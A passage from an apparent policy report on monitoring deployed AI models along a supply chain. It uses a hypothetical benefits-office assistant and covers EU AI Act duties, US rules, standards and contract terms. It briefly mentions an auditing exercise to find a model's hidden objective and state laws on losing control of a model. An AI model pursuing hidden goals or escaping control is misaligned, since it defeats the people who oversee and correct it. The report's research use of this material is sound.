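| Model developer | Weights, training and test results; if it hosts the model, also serving changes and traffic from many customers | The model, its default settings and its retirement date |
| Cloud company, if the supplier uses one | The machines, numerical precision and filters on its own platform | How it serves the model |
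| System supplier | Instructions, retrieved rules, tool calls and its own logs | Everything around the model, and which version it requests |
| Benefits office | The law, caseworkers' habits, complaints, appeals and final decisions | The decision, and whether staff use the assistant |
| Applicant | Their own circumstances and the decision letter | Nothing directly, but they can complain or appeal |

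Only the developer or a large host can compare traffic from many customers. If 60 organisations use the same model to read payslips and each finds one garbled figure a month, each will probably blame a bad scan. A developer that could search all their traffic might find 60 similar errors and trace them to one faulty server. This works for errors visible in the text, but a wrongful refusal of a benefit looks like any other refusal to someone who doesn't know the benefit rules and the applicant's circumstances.

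### Who could notice, explain and repair one wrongful refusal

In one case, the new model version causes a refusal by wrongly counting disability payments as earnings. The applicant earns 1,100 a month and receives 250 in disability payments, so the assistant compares 1,350 with the limit of 1,300. It recommends refusal, and the caseworker agrees.

The applicant has the best chance of noticing the mistake, but only if the letter shows how the office calculated the income. The office could also find it in a random review or on appeal. The supplier's software records a normal request and a well-formed answer, and the developer sees the same thing if it is allowed to read the exchange.

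Explaining the mistake takes more than one party. The office can see that someone or something added the disability payment. The supplier can send the logged request to the old and new versions and find that only the new one adds it. The developer would have to investigate why, and might discover that it had added training examples from a country where such payments count as income. In an exercise cited by Rao and colleagues, several teams had to find a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

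Only the office can grant the benefit and pay the arrears. The supplier can protect later applicants by returning to the old version, or by having ordinary code calculate the income before passing it to the model. The developer could correct the model for every customer, but this might take months, and the developer may not agree that the model is at fault, because adding the payment is correct in some countries.

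Outsiders who study such cases have the same problem attributing failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, separates the deployer, the provider of the system and the "upstream provider", which supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. Under its rules, the benefits office is the deployer because it runs the system on other people, and the model developer is the upstream provider in this case. If an outdated rule store had caused the refusal, the fault would lie in a different component, perhaps from a different company. The researchers assign these roles from news articles, which seldom contain a technical diagnosis, so their rules let them record a party as unknown.

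### Where information gets lost

The office has to tell the supplier about the refusal, and the supplier has to tell the developer. Rao and colleagues describe such information sharing as immature. Participants in the NIST workshops asked which measurements organisations should report up the chain towards the developer, which they should report down, and under what circumstances. Rao and colleagues also quote the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer collects this information, through monitoring or from its customers, and shares it with them.

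Privacy is one obstacle, often a deliberate one. A developer may have promised its business customers not to share their activity logs. The benefits office would probably insist on such a promise. But if the terms prevent the developer from reading applications, it can't find errors in them.

Short retention periods have a similar effect. If the host deletes requests after 30 days and an appeal takes four months, the developer has no record of the disputed request by the time anyone knows it matters, which leaves the supplier's log as the only technical evidence.

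Cloud companies that host models can widen the gap between what the developer and the deployer see. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared nine developers and seven hosts. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service turns on content filters by default that OpenAI's own interface doesn't have. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Together AI was the only host of the seven that published the numerical precision at which it runs each model. A supplier may therefore report a real fault on one platform that the developer can't reproduce on its own interface.

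Companies also have reasons to withhold information. Workshop participants told NIST that "much relevant information is proprietary" and that organisations lack incentives to report incidents. Details of a model can be trade secrets, and disclosing information about training data can expose a developer to lawsuits. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which drew on interviews, found that developers often give such disclosures low priority unless they help to sell a product or satisfy a regulator. Further down the chain, a supplier that reports a fault may lose the contract, and an office that reports wrongful refusals may have to reopen thousands of cases.

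Some use is invisible to all the organisations that should be monitoring it. Participants mentioned staff who use AI services through personal accounts or devices even though their employer provides an approved tool. If a caseworker pastes a difficult letter into a chatbot on a personal account, neither the office nor the supplier will know that a second model influenced the decision.

It matters who is responsible for closing these gaps. Participants raised this several times, asking "Who should do monitoring?" and, if monitoring finds something, "who can act on it?" Rao and colleagues list responsibility among their open questions but don't propose an answer. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, match unsolved problems to the organisations best placed to solve them, but they leave out monitoring to keep the project manageable.

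### How much developers disclose

Customers and researchers can learn some of what they need from public documents. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. Seven indicators concern monitoring after deployment:

- a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws;
- a process for reporting flaws responsibly;
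- a policy on legal action against researchers who test the model in good faith;
- the reporting of security incidents;
- the reporting of misuse;
- coordination with governments;
- a way for users to give feedback, with a summary of what they report.

The average score on these seven was 43%. IBM met all seven, Writer met six, AI21 Labs and OpenAI met five each, Amazon and Anthropic met four each, Google and Mistral met three each, and Meta met two. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. These scores measure whether a company publicly describes its arrangements, so a company could score well and still miss a serious fault.

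Developers disclosed even less about what happens once people use their models. The average score was 25% for usage data and 29% for impact, which covers who uses the model and in which products. Writer scored 100% on usage data and IBM 80%, although both report that they lack key information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. A developer can earn a point on the index for information it doesn't have by admitting this and naming who does have it. This is a fair way to score openness, but it means a developer can score high while lacking much of the information.

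The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Stricter questions may explain part of the fall, since 55 of the indicators were new. The 2025 edition seems to be the latest. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an October study of what developers publish about pretraining, takes its indicators from that edition.

Partnership on AI's more recent *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 developers, nine of them also in the index. According to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the analysts reviewed more than 150 documents and divided four information-sharing practices into 19 activities. They found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but not about how common harms and serious incidents are. The leading companies had made moderate progress since 2025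 in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the others had made limited progress.

A customer also needs to know whether published results apply to the model it calls. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model behind the interface is the one the developer tested. For example, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 uses the name "gpt-5-thinking", while customers request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version, but some of its figures are the highest scores from several internal versions.

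Eight of the nine keep a changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe how each version's behaviour changed, and only two mark the changes that affect safety. One researcher did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so a second scorer might have reached slightly different totals. Better disclosure is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a checksum.

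### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a warning or a corrected version, but it usually doesn't know who runs a copy and can't make anyone install the correction. Perhaps no organisation sees most of the model's use. Partnership on AI found that guidance on reporting the impacts of open models is hard to put into practice, which reduces how much developers report.

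If the supplier runs its own copy of the model, it also has to monitor the serving software and security updates, and no outside party will notice faults in them for the office.

A developer might discover that its model confuses day and month in scanned letters. If it hosts the model, it could correct the fault for all its customers, including those who had never noticed it. With an open-weight model, the supplier has to see the warning, recognise that it runs an affected version and test the replacement. This is harder if the supplier uses a copy that a third company fine-tuned and renamed. The supplier therefore needs a record of which models its copy came from and a named person who follows the original developer's notices.

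A developer that releases a model's weights can still publish known failures and test sets, and it can accept reports from anyone who runs a copy. Among the companies in the transparency index whose main model has open weights, IBM met all seven monitoring indicators and AI21 Labs met five, while Alibaba and DeepSeek met none. Open weights alone can't explain these differences.

### The argument that duties should follow knowledge and control

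One answer to the question of who should monitor is that each organisation should monitor what it can observe and change. The argument has four premises:

1. An organisation can monitor only what it can observe or could reasonably find out.
2. Finding a fault protects people only if someone who can stop or repair it learns of it.
3. When one organisation builds on another's model, knowledge and control lie with several organisations.
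4. An organisation that controls a source of risk to other people owes them reasonable care.

Each organisation should therefore monitor the parts it knows and controls, and tell the others about findings that only they can act on.

The claim about observation is hard to dispute, but it needs the words "could reasonably find out". Without them, a developer could avoid a duty by keeping no records, and an office could avoid one by never asking why appeals succeed. A law or contract can also change what an organisation is able to see, so current gaps in its knowledge shouldn't determine its future duties.

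Control over repairs is important, but the argument shouldn't exclude observers who lack it, because they can still help. An advice charity can't repair the assistant or reverse a refusal, but if it publishes 30 similar cases, the office will find it much harder to treat each one as an isolated mistake.

There is good evidence that knowledge and control are divided between developers and deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that model developers generally have more expertise and resources, while suppliers and deployers understand the setting better. It also warns that software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, which can make risk management less effective when users lack practical control. A company that trains its own model and uses it only internally is an exception, because it would hold all the duties itself.

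The moral part of the argument is the duty of care. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) defends a version in which a party that controls monitoring, revision and the thresholds for intervention takes on such duties. Its case is strongest for products that people return to over a long period, such as companions and tutoring assistants, and may not extend to open-weight models that users run themselves. The case fits benefit applicants poorly because they neither chose the assistant nor use it. The office's duty to them is easier to establish because it makes a decision about their income and they can't apply elsewhere.

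### Objections and replies

Small deployers may lack the skill to monitor a model themselves. Workshop participants told NIST that qualified experts are hard to hire, and one warned that an organisation without them could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Rao and colleagues also cite a finding that many US federal agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms. If a town with two IT staff had to test a language model for statistical drift, it would probably do it badly or not at all.

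The deployer's important knowledge is mostly non-technical. A town's benefits staff can recognise a wrongful refusal, record why they reversed it and send that record to the supplier, which can do the statistics. Small offices can also pool their records. If a fault causes one wrongful refusal in every 1,000 applications, an office with 200 applications a week will have one about every five weeks, with a 45% chance of none in four weeks. Fifty such offices together will have about ten a week. They would need to share only the date, the software version and the type of error, not names or letters, but they would have to agree on what counts as the same error.

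The developer earns money from every customer, while each customer pays for its own checks of the model. If 200 suppliers each spend ten hours a week testing the same hosted model for changes, they spend 2,000 hours a week on nearly identical work. It would be cheaper, and arguably fairer, for the developer to do this work once. That is a good reason to make the developer responsible for common checks of the weights and serving software, and perhaps to have it pay for some of its customers' monitoring too. But it doesn't justify relying on the developer alone, because Anthropic's own evaluations missed the serving faults of 2025, and no developer can test for errors in benefit law that it has never read.

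Sharing duties can also weaken effort. A supplier working alone may find 70% of faults, but if the office is also checking, each may relax and find only 40%. Assuming that they miss faults independently, together they find 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%, less than the supplier found alone. If both kept up their effort and found 70% each, they would find 91% together. Two sets of checks are therefore worth having only if neither organisation can use the other as an excuse to do less. One remedy is to make a single named organisation responsible for each signal and treat any other checks as a backup. The office could also occasionally put a fault into a test copy of the system to see who reports it and how quickly.

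Closer monitoring by the developer would also intrude on the people it is meant to protect. With full access to the assistant's traffic, the developer would receive 520,000 applications a year from this one office. It can do much of its monitoring without them, by sending its own test requests, watching its servers for errors and reviewing privacy-preserving summaries of use. The office's staff can examine individual cases. Partnership on AI is optimistic that developers that host their own services can learn how and why people use models without compromising privacy. That may be true of common uses, but rare harms can disappear from aggregated results. Detecting deliberate misuse across many customers may also require some access to content, and the argument from knowledge and control isn't enough to determine how much.

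Independent bodies can fill some of the remaining gaps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that public incident databases and market regulators can reveal incidents that a company's own monitoring misses, but don't replace it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found that outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and differences between groups more broadly and rigorously than developers did. But only developers can report authoritatively on matters such as the source of the training data. One workshop participant pointed out that outside evaluations often happen only once, which makes them a poor substitute for monitoring. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could discourage it.

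### Dividing the work

Applied to the benefits assistant, the argument would give roughly this division:

| What to monitor | Who is answerable | Who needs to hear of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, servers and default settings | Developer, or the cloud company for its own platform | Supplier |
| Model behaviour on the reference set | Supplier | Office and developer |
| Rule editions, scans, tools and filters | Supplier | Office |
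| Wrongful refusals, overrides and appeals | Office | Supplier, and the developer if the model is the cause |
| Similar errors across many offices | A shared body or regulator | All the offices, their suppliers and the developer |

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, November 2026) makes a simpler proposal for monitoring after deployment. A product's developers track drift and the stability of the system. The organisations that adopt the product check whether clinical work remains safe or, for a consumer product, whether users are safe and how they use it. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues expect complaints and serious incidents to be insufficient on their own, partly because doctors and patients change what they ask as they get used to a new model.

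The division matches what each side can see, since a hospital is better placed than a software company to notice that a summary left out an allergy. But it doesn't give the developer of the underlying model a separate task after deployment. That model is tested in an earlier phase, before anyone has built a product on it, and later findings are meant to feed into the next version. This causes little difficulty when one company makes both the model and the product, as Google does. All but two of the paper's authors work there. But a supplier that rents a model from someone else would still need the developer to report changes and serving faults.

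Making the product's developer responsible for monitoring drift is also only partly workable. The developer can detect data drift, but the evidence of concept drift is in the adopting organisation's records. The paper acknowledges that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations. In the benefits office, a monthly file listing each application's reference number, the final decision and the reason for any reversal would give the supplier most of the evidence it lacks.

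## Monitoring duties in law, standards and contracts

Whether the benefits office must send its supplier such a file depends on the law and on their contract. The EU AI Act of 2024, amended in July 2026, is the most detailed law on the subject. It puts most duties on the system's provider, which is the supplier in the example. The model developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose AI model.

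Most of the monitoring rules cover only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists these by use, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but an assistant that recommends refusing benefits would have trouble qualifying for the exemption. The high-risk duties can't apply to the assistant before 2 December 2027.

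### The supplier's monitoring plan and incident reports

Under *Article 72* in the European Commission's consolidated text, the supplier must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The purpose is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The supplier must base this work on a written plan and, where relevant, analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

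Article 72 requires the monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but gives no frequency, sample size or alarm level. It doesn't mention pretrained models either, so a supplier could write a plan that measures only the finished system. The supplier would then struggle to explain a fall in accuracy after a model change.

Under Article 72, the data "may be provided by deployers", so that article alone doesn't oblige the office to send its monthly file. The office has a separate duty to inform the supplier "where relevant". That duty probably covers a cluster of wrongful refusals, but it's less clear that it covers 10,000 routine outcomes a week.

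*Article 73* in the European Commission's text of the AI Act requires the supplier to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes the definition of a serious incident as one in which the system led, directly or indirectly, to one of the outcomes below.

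| Outcome | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 days for a "widespread infringement" |

These are maximum time limits. The supplier must generally report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and can send an incomplete report first.

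For the benefits office, fundamental rights are the most relevant category. A pattern of refusals that breached EU discrimination law would qualify, but a single mistake in calculating someone's income might not, even if the family fell behind on its rent. Many of the harm signals described earlier would therefore never reach a regulator through this route.

The 15 days start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the office's awareness counts and the office waits 12 days to call the supplier, the supplier has three days left.

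After reporting, the supplier must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system while investigating in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This shouldn't prevent a rollback to protect applicants, but the supplier should save the faulty configuration first. It can't save a hosted model, which the developer may change or retire during the investigation.

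The report goes to a different body if one company or group makes both the model and the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for most such systems. If the benefits office bought its assistant directly from the model developer, the developer would report to the AI Office, which would pass the information to a national authority.

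The Commission published its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* in September 2025. According to the draft, one aim of incident reporting is to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns. The final version was due in August 2025 but had still not been published when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* covered the July amendments. At that time, only a few countries had told the Commission which national body would be their contact point.

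### The office's duties

*Article 26* in the European Commission's text requires a deployer to use a high-risk system according to its instructions, to assign competent people to oversee it, and to monitor its operation "on the basis of the instructions for use". The supplier writes those instructions, so it has a lot of influence over how much the office must monitor. The office should track overrides by type of benefit if the instructions require it, but a weekly look at a dashboard might be enough if they only recommend "regular review".

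If the office has reason to think that the system, used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. The milder responses described earlier, such as a second review of certain refusals, aren't included in Article 26. It is uncertain whether the office could comply by suspending recommendations for one kind of case. If it couldn't find the extra 1,670 working hours a week, it would then have to let the backlog grow or break the law.

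If a serious incident occurs, the office must immediately inform the supplier and then the authority. If it can't reach the supplier, the reporting rules of Article 73 apply to the office itself.

The office must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. Six months may be too short. If applicants have three months to appeal and a hearing takes another four, the office could lawfully delete the log a month before the hearing. The supplier must also keep the logs on its own machines, which the office doesn't control, for at least six months.

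Monitoring for discrimination is also harder because EU data protection law restricts the use of information about health or ethnicity. The July amendments added Article 4a, which allows deployers to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. The office would have to show that other data wouldn't do, restrict access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It also must not give other parties access to the data, so it would have to calculate refusal rates by disability itself and send the supplier only the totals. Article 4a expressly does not require deployers to do this work.

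### When the office becomes the provider

Even without building anything, a deployer takes on the supplier's duties under *Article 25* in the European Commission's text if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

An organisation can easily change an AI system's purpose to a high-risk one by accident. Suppose an office licenses a general chatbot to draft emails, and a manager tells caseworkers to use it to assess eligibility. That change makes the office the provider, so it has to write a monitoring plan, among other duties.

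The chatbot's original provider then has to help. Since the July amendments, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and the office would then have all the duties of a provider without a right to the information it needs to carry them out.

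A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing the model could qualify. The provider can make this less likely by describing future replacements in the original assessment, including the tests a new model must pass. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* advise providers of high-risk systems to anticipate how a system will evolve. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on duties along the supply chain, according to a document on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments exchange information.

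### Agreements with the model developer

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component of it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July amendments added "AI model" to the list of components and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

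This is the closest the Act comes to making the model developer support the supplier's monitoring, but the Act lets the parties decide what their agreement contains. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) sees some advantage in this flexibility but warns that component suppliers may withdraw from high-risk markets if the duties seem uncertain or excessive. The think tank that published the paper received support or input for the series from Microsoft and other companies, which is clearly relevant to that warning. However, Schnurr also considers information sharing vital for compliance.

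Schnurr describes supply chains in which such an agreement is hard to get. A supplier that rents a model through a cloud company may have a contract only with the cloud company. An assistant that calls an outside web service may depend on a company that doesn't know its service is part of a high-risk system. In the benefits office, that service could be the website where the currency tool gets its exchange rates. The exemption for free and open-source components doesn't clearly help, because many such services are free to use but not open-source.

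The exemption also does not cover general-purpose models. A supplier that downloads an open-weight model would therefore need a written agreement with the model's developer, who may not know the supplier exists. The licence might serve as that agreement, but a standard licence rarely promises technical help.

### The model developer's own duties

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give suppliers enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and to keep that documentation up to date. The required contents include the model's architecture, release date, input formats and acceptable uses. The developer doesn't have to document the numerical precision at which a host runs the model, or changes to the serving software. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from this duty unless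 the model presents systemic risk.

Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the developers of such models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure them, and track and report serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that this reporting duty is separate from the supplier's and that the draft guidance does not cover it. The Commission published a reporting template for these developers in November 2025.

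The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Its safety and security chapter covers monitoring after release and sets deadlines for a first incident report, ranging from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for other serious harm. The transparency chapter commits developers to answer suppliers' requests for additional information, normally within 14 days.

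These rules would help the benefits office only indirectly. A model that starts to count disability payments as earnings would probably not create a systemic risk, and the developer may never learn of the refused claims. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the system's provider and the model's provider can both have duties at the same time. A supplier that fine-tunes the model could become the provider of a modified model, but the Commission's guidelines set the indicative threshold at a third of the original training computation, and fine-tuning on past benefit decisions would use far less.

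### Whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply

The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates are now as follows:

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, and enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models |
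| 2 August 2027 | Compliance for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

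The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems, set the requirements for them, and include Articles 25 and 26. It does not cover Articles 72 and 73, which are in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general application date did not change, so these two articles formally began to apply on 2 August 2026.

Published guides give different dates for when these duties apply. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives August 2026 for both articles, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date for incident reporting. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, dates incident reporting to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August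 2028 for regulated products.

The central bank's reading is better in practice. Articles 72 and 73 bind providers of high-risk systems, but Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, doesn't apply yet. Article 72 also requires providers to check compliance with requirements that have been postponed. The strongest evidence is Article 111, which covers systems already in use. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the high-risk rules begin, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date, except for the rules on prohibited practices. Every Annex III system now in use reached the market before those rules begin for such systems in December 2027, so neither Article 72 nor Article 73 can bind its provider yet.

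The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is consistent with this, since monitoring of high-risk systems is not on its list of what authorities began to enforce in August 2026. A court could still disagree, but a supplier that files no Article 73 report in 2026 seems to face little legal risk.

The grace period for older systems is shorter for public authorities. If the assistant is in use before 2 December 2027 and its design stays the same, the supplier and the office have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Commission's FAQ gives 31 December 2030, which conflicts with the amended law, so the office should use the August date.

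A system built on a hosted model may not get that much time. One of the Claude versions described earlier lasted exactly a year, so the assistant would probably need at least one new model between the end of 2027 and August 2030. The full rules would apply from then on if replacing the model counts as a significant change in design, but the amendments don't settle whether it does.

Other laws already apply. If the assistant sends an applicant's medical letter to the wrong person, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation normally requires the office to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. National laws on benefits and discrimination also cover a wrongful refusal, whether or not a model recommended it.

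### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, and NIST's recommendation on monitoring pretrained models, MANAGE 3.2, is voluntary. Federal agencies have firmer rules in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people.

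Agencies must test such systems before use and then monitor them in operation. The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes in its data or context of use. This explicitly covers data drift and model changes, which Article 72 leaves implicit. An agency that doesn't meet the minimum practices must stop using the system for that purpose unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind state and local governments, which run many US benefit programmes, or the companies that supply models.

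Reporting rules for medical devices also apply to devices that use AI. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hospitals have 10 working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. The hospital's report therefore reaches someone who can investigate the device. In most of the United States, the benefits office has no such reporting link.

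The FDA can also approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to an AI device, how it will test them and how it will assess their effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time. The EU's definition of a substantial modification allows something similar, but the FDA's version is more developed. These plans work better for a manufacturer that controls its model than for one that rents a model and can't foresee how the next version will differ.

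In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued supervisory guidance advising banks to monitor their models continuously, compare predictions with outcomes, and apply the same principles to models from vendors. The OCC's 2026 framework for examiners also covers monitoring and vendors. Supervisory guidance isn't law, but a bank that ignores it can expect criticism from its examiners, so the guidance has more practical force than a voluntary framework.

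Some states regulate the developers of the largest models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. These laws concern catastrophic risks, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model. Thousands of wrongful benefit refusals would not normally count as a reportable incident, even if one developer's model caused all of them.

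### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It is voluntary, but a buyer can require it in a contract, and an outside body can certify that an organisation meets it.

Under the standard, an organisation must decide what to monitor and measure, which methods to use, and when to take measurements and evaluate the results. It must keep evidence of this, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists controls for monitoring in operation, event logs, communication about incidents, and the division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the decision.

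A certificate is evidence that the supplier has a working process, but not that the assistant's recommendations are accurate. A supplier could choose to measure only response times, follow its procedure and still miss the outdated income limit. The certificate also has a stated scope, which might cover the supplier's software development but not the team that maintains the benefit rules. The office should read the scope and ask the supplier what it measures.

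Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't by itself demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. A system is presumed to meet the Act's requirements if the provider follows harmonised European standards listed in the EU's Official Journal. Delays to those standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

### Contract terms that make monitoring possible

The contract is the office's main source of rights for now, because the AI Act's high-risk rules have been postponed and most US rules are aimed at particular sectors. The office needs terms with the supplier, and the supplier needs matching terms with the developer. A supplier that promises the office six months' notice of a new model but gets only 60 days from the developer may be unable to keep its promise.

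**Notice of model changes.** The contract should define a model change to include any change to the weights, numerical precision, default settings, standing instructions, filters or stored rules. If the office needs three months to approve a new version and the supplier needs four weeks for parallel running and gradual release, they need about 120 days' notice of a retirement. Only one of the four OpenAI and Anthropic retirements listed earlier came with that much notice, so the supplier should keep a tested replacement ready. For urgent security fixes, the contract could allow notice within 24 hours after the change.

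The supplier should agree to request a pinned, dated version of the model, tell the office which one, and not switch without approval. The supplier can't guarantee that the host will leave that version unchanged, but it can agree to test for changes and report what it finds.

**Access to logs.** The contract should entitle the office to the full record of any disputed application within, say, five working days, in a format its own staff can read. It should also require the records to be kept until any appeal ends, as far as data protection law allows.

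If the supplier and the office each had to notify the other of an incident within one working day, the supplier would have most of the AI Act's 15 days left to investigate. The threshold for notice should be lower than the Act's definition of a serious incident. For example, the supplier might have to report any fault that may have changed more than ten recommendations, even if nobody has yet established harm.

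**Audit rights.** The office needs permission to send its own test cases through the whole system, see the supplier's weekly scores and have an outside expert examine the records. The developer's terms may forbid benchmarking, so the supplier should check them before it signs. The developer is unlikely to give a small customer access to its servers, so the supplier may have to accept an independent auditor's report instead.

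**Exit.** The contract should let the office suspend the assistant without a penalty, take its logs and test cases in a usable form, and get help for a few months while it moves to another system. Otherwise, an office that discovers serious errors may keep using the assistant because leaving is too expensive. The US government's companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, also tells agencies to protect themselves against dependence on one vendor.

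Public buyers can base their contracts on model clauses for AI purchases. A group of public buyers published an updated set in March 2025 with the European Commission's support, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The AI Office may also recommend voluntary terms for contracts between providers and their component suppliers. These templates cover general terms, but the parties still have to set the numbers, such as how far accuracy can fall before the supplier has to act.

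Bargaining power limits what any contract template can achieve. The supplier of a single benefits assistant will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms. It may do better with a cloud company that sets later retirement dates for its models, or with an open-weight model it runs itself. Several public offices buying together could also ask for terms that no single office would get.

### Who does each task in the benefits office

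The legal duties in this table are the ones the AI Act imposes once its high-risk rules apply to the assistant. Until then, the supplier's and office's duties under Articles 25, 26, 72 and 73 are in effect good practice, unless the contract includes them.

| Task | Party | Legal duty | Contract term | Good practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse performance in use | Supplier | Yes, Article 72 | Office sends final decisions and reversals monthly | Run the 500 reference applications weekly |
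| Check rules, scans, tools and filters | Supplier | Only as part of Article 72 | New rules loaded by the day they take effect | Check the rule edition in every request |
| Monitor weights, servers and default settings | Developer or cloud company | Partly, Article 55 for systemic-risk models | Notice of changes, pinned version | Supplier tests for changes several times a day |
| Monitor how caseworkers use recommendations | Office | Yes, Article 26 | Instructions state what to track | Test caseworkers with old cases and wrong recommendations |
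| Review a random sample of decisions | Office | No specific duty | Results shared with the supplier | 400 cases a week, judged without the recommendation |
| Compare wrongful refusals between groups | Office | No, but Article 4a permits it under conditions | Office shares totals only | Every three months |
| Keep logs | Supplier and office | Yes, at least six months | Access to each other's records | Keep disputed cases until appeals end |
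| Report serious incidents | Office to supplier and authority; supplier to authority | Yes, Articles 26 and 73 | Notice within one working day | One named person on each side |
| Suspend a risky system | Office | Yes, Article 26 | No penalty for suspension | Decide 200 cases a week without the assistant |
| Test a replacement model | Supplier | New assessment if it is a substantial modification | 120 days' notice and the office's approval | Parallel running, then gradual release |
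| Find and correct old decisions | Office | Depends on national benefit law | Supplier lists the affected applications | Search the whole period of the fault |
| Follow incidents elsewhere | Supplier | No specific duty | Supplier passes on relevant warnings | Check developers' notices weekly |
| Compare errors across offices | No one | No | Permission to share reports without names | A shared body collects them |

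### Tasks that nobody has to do

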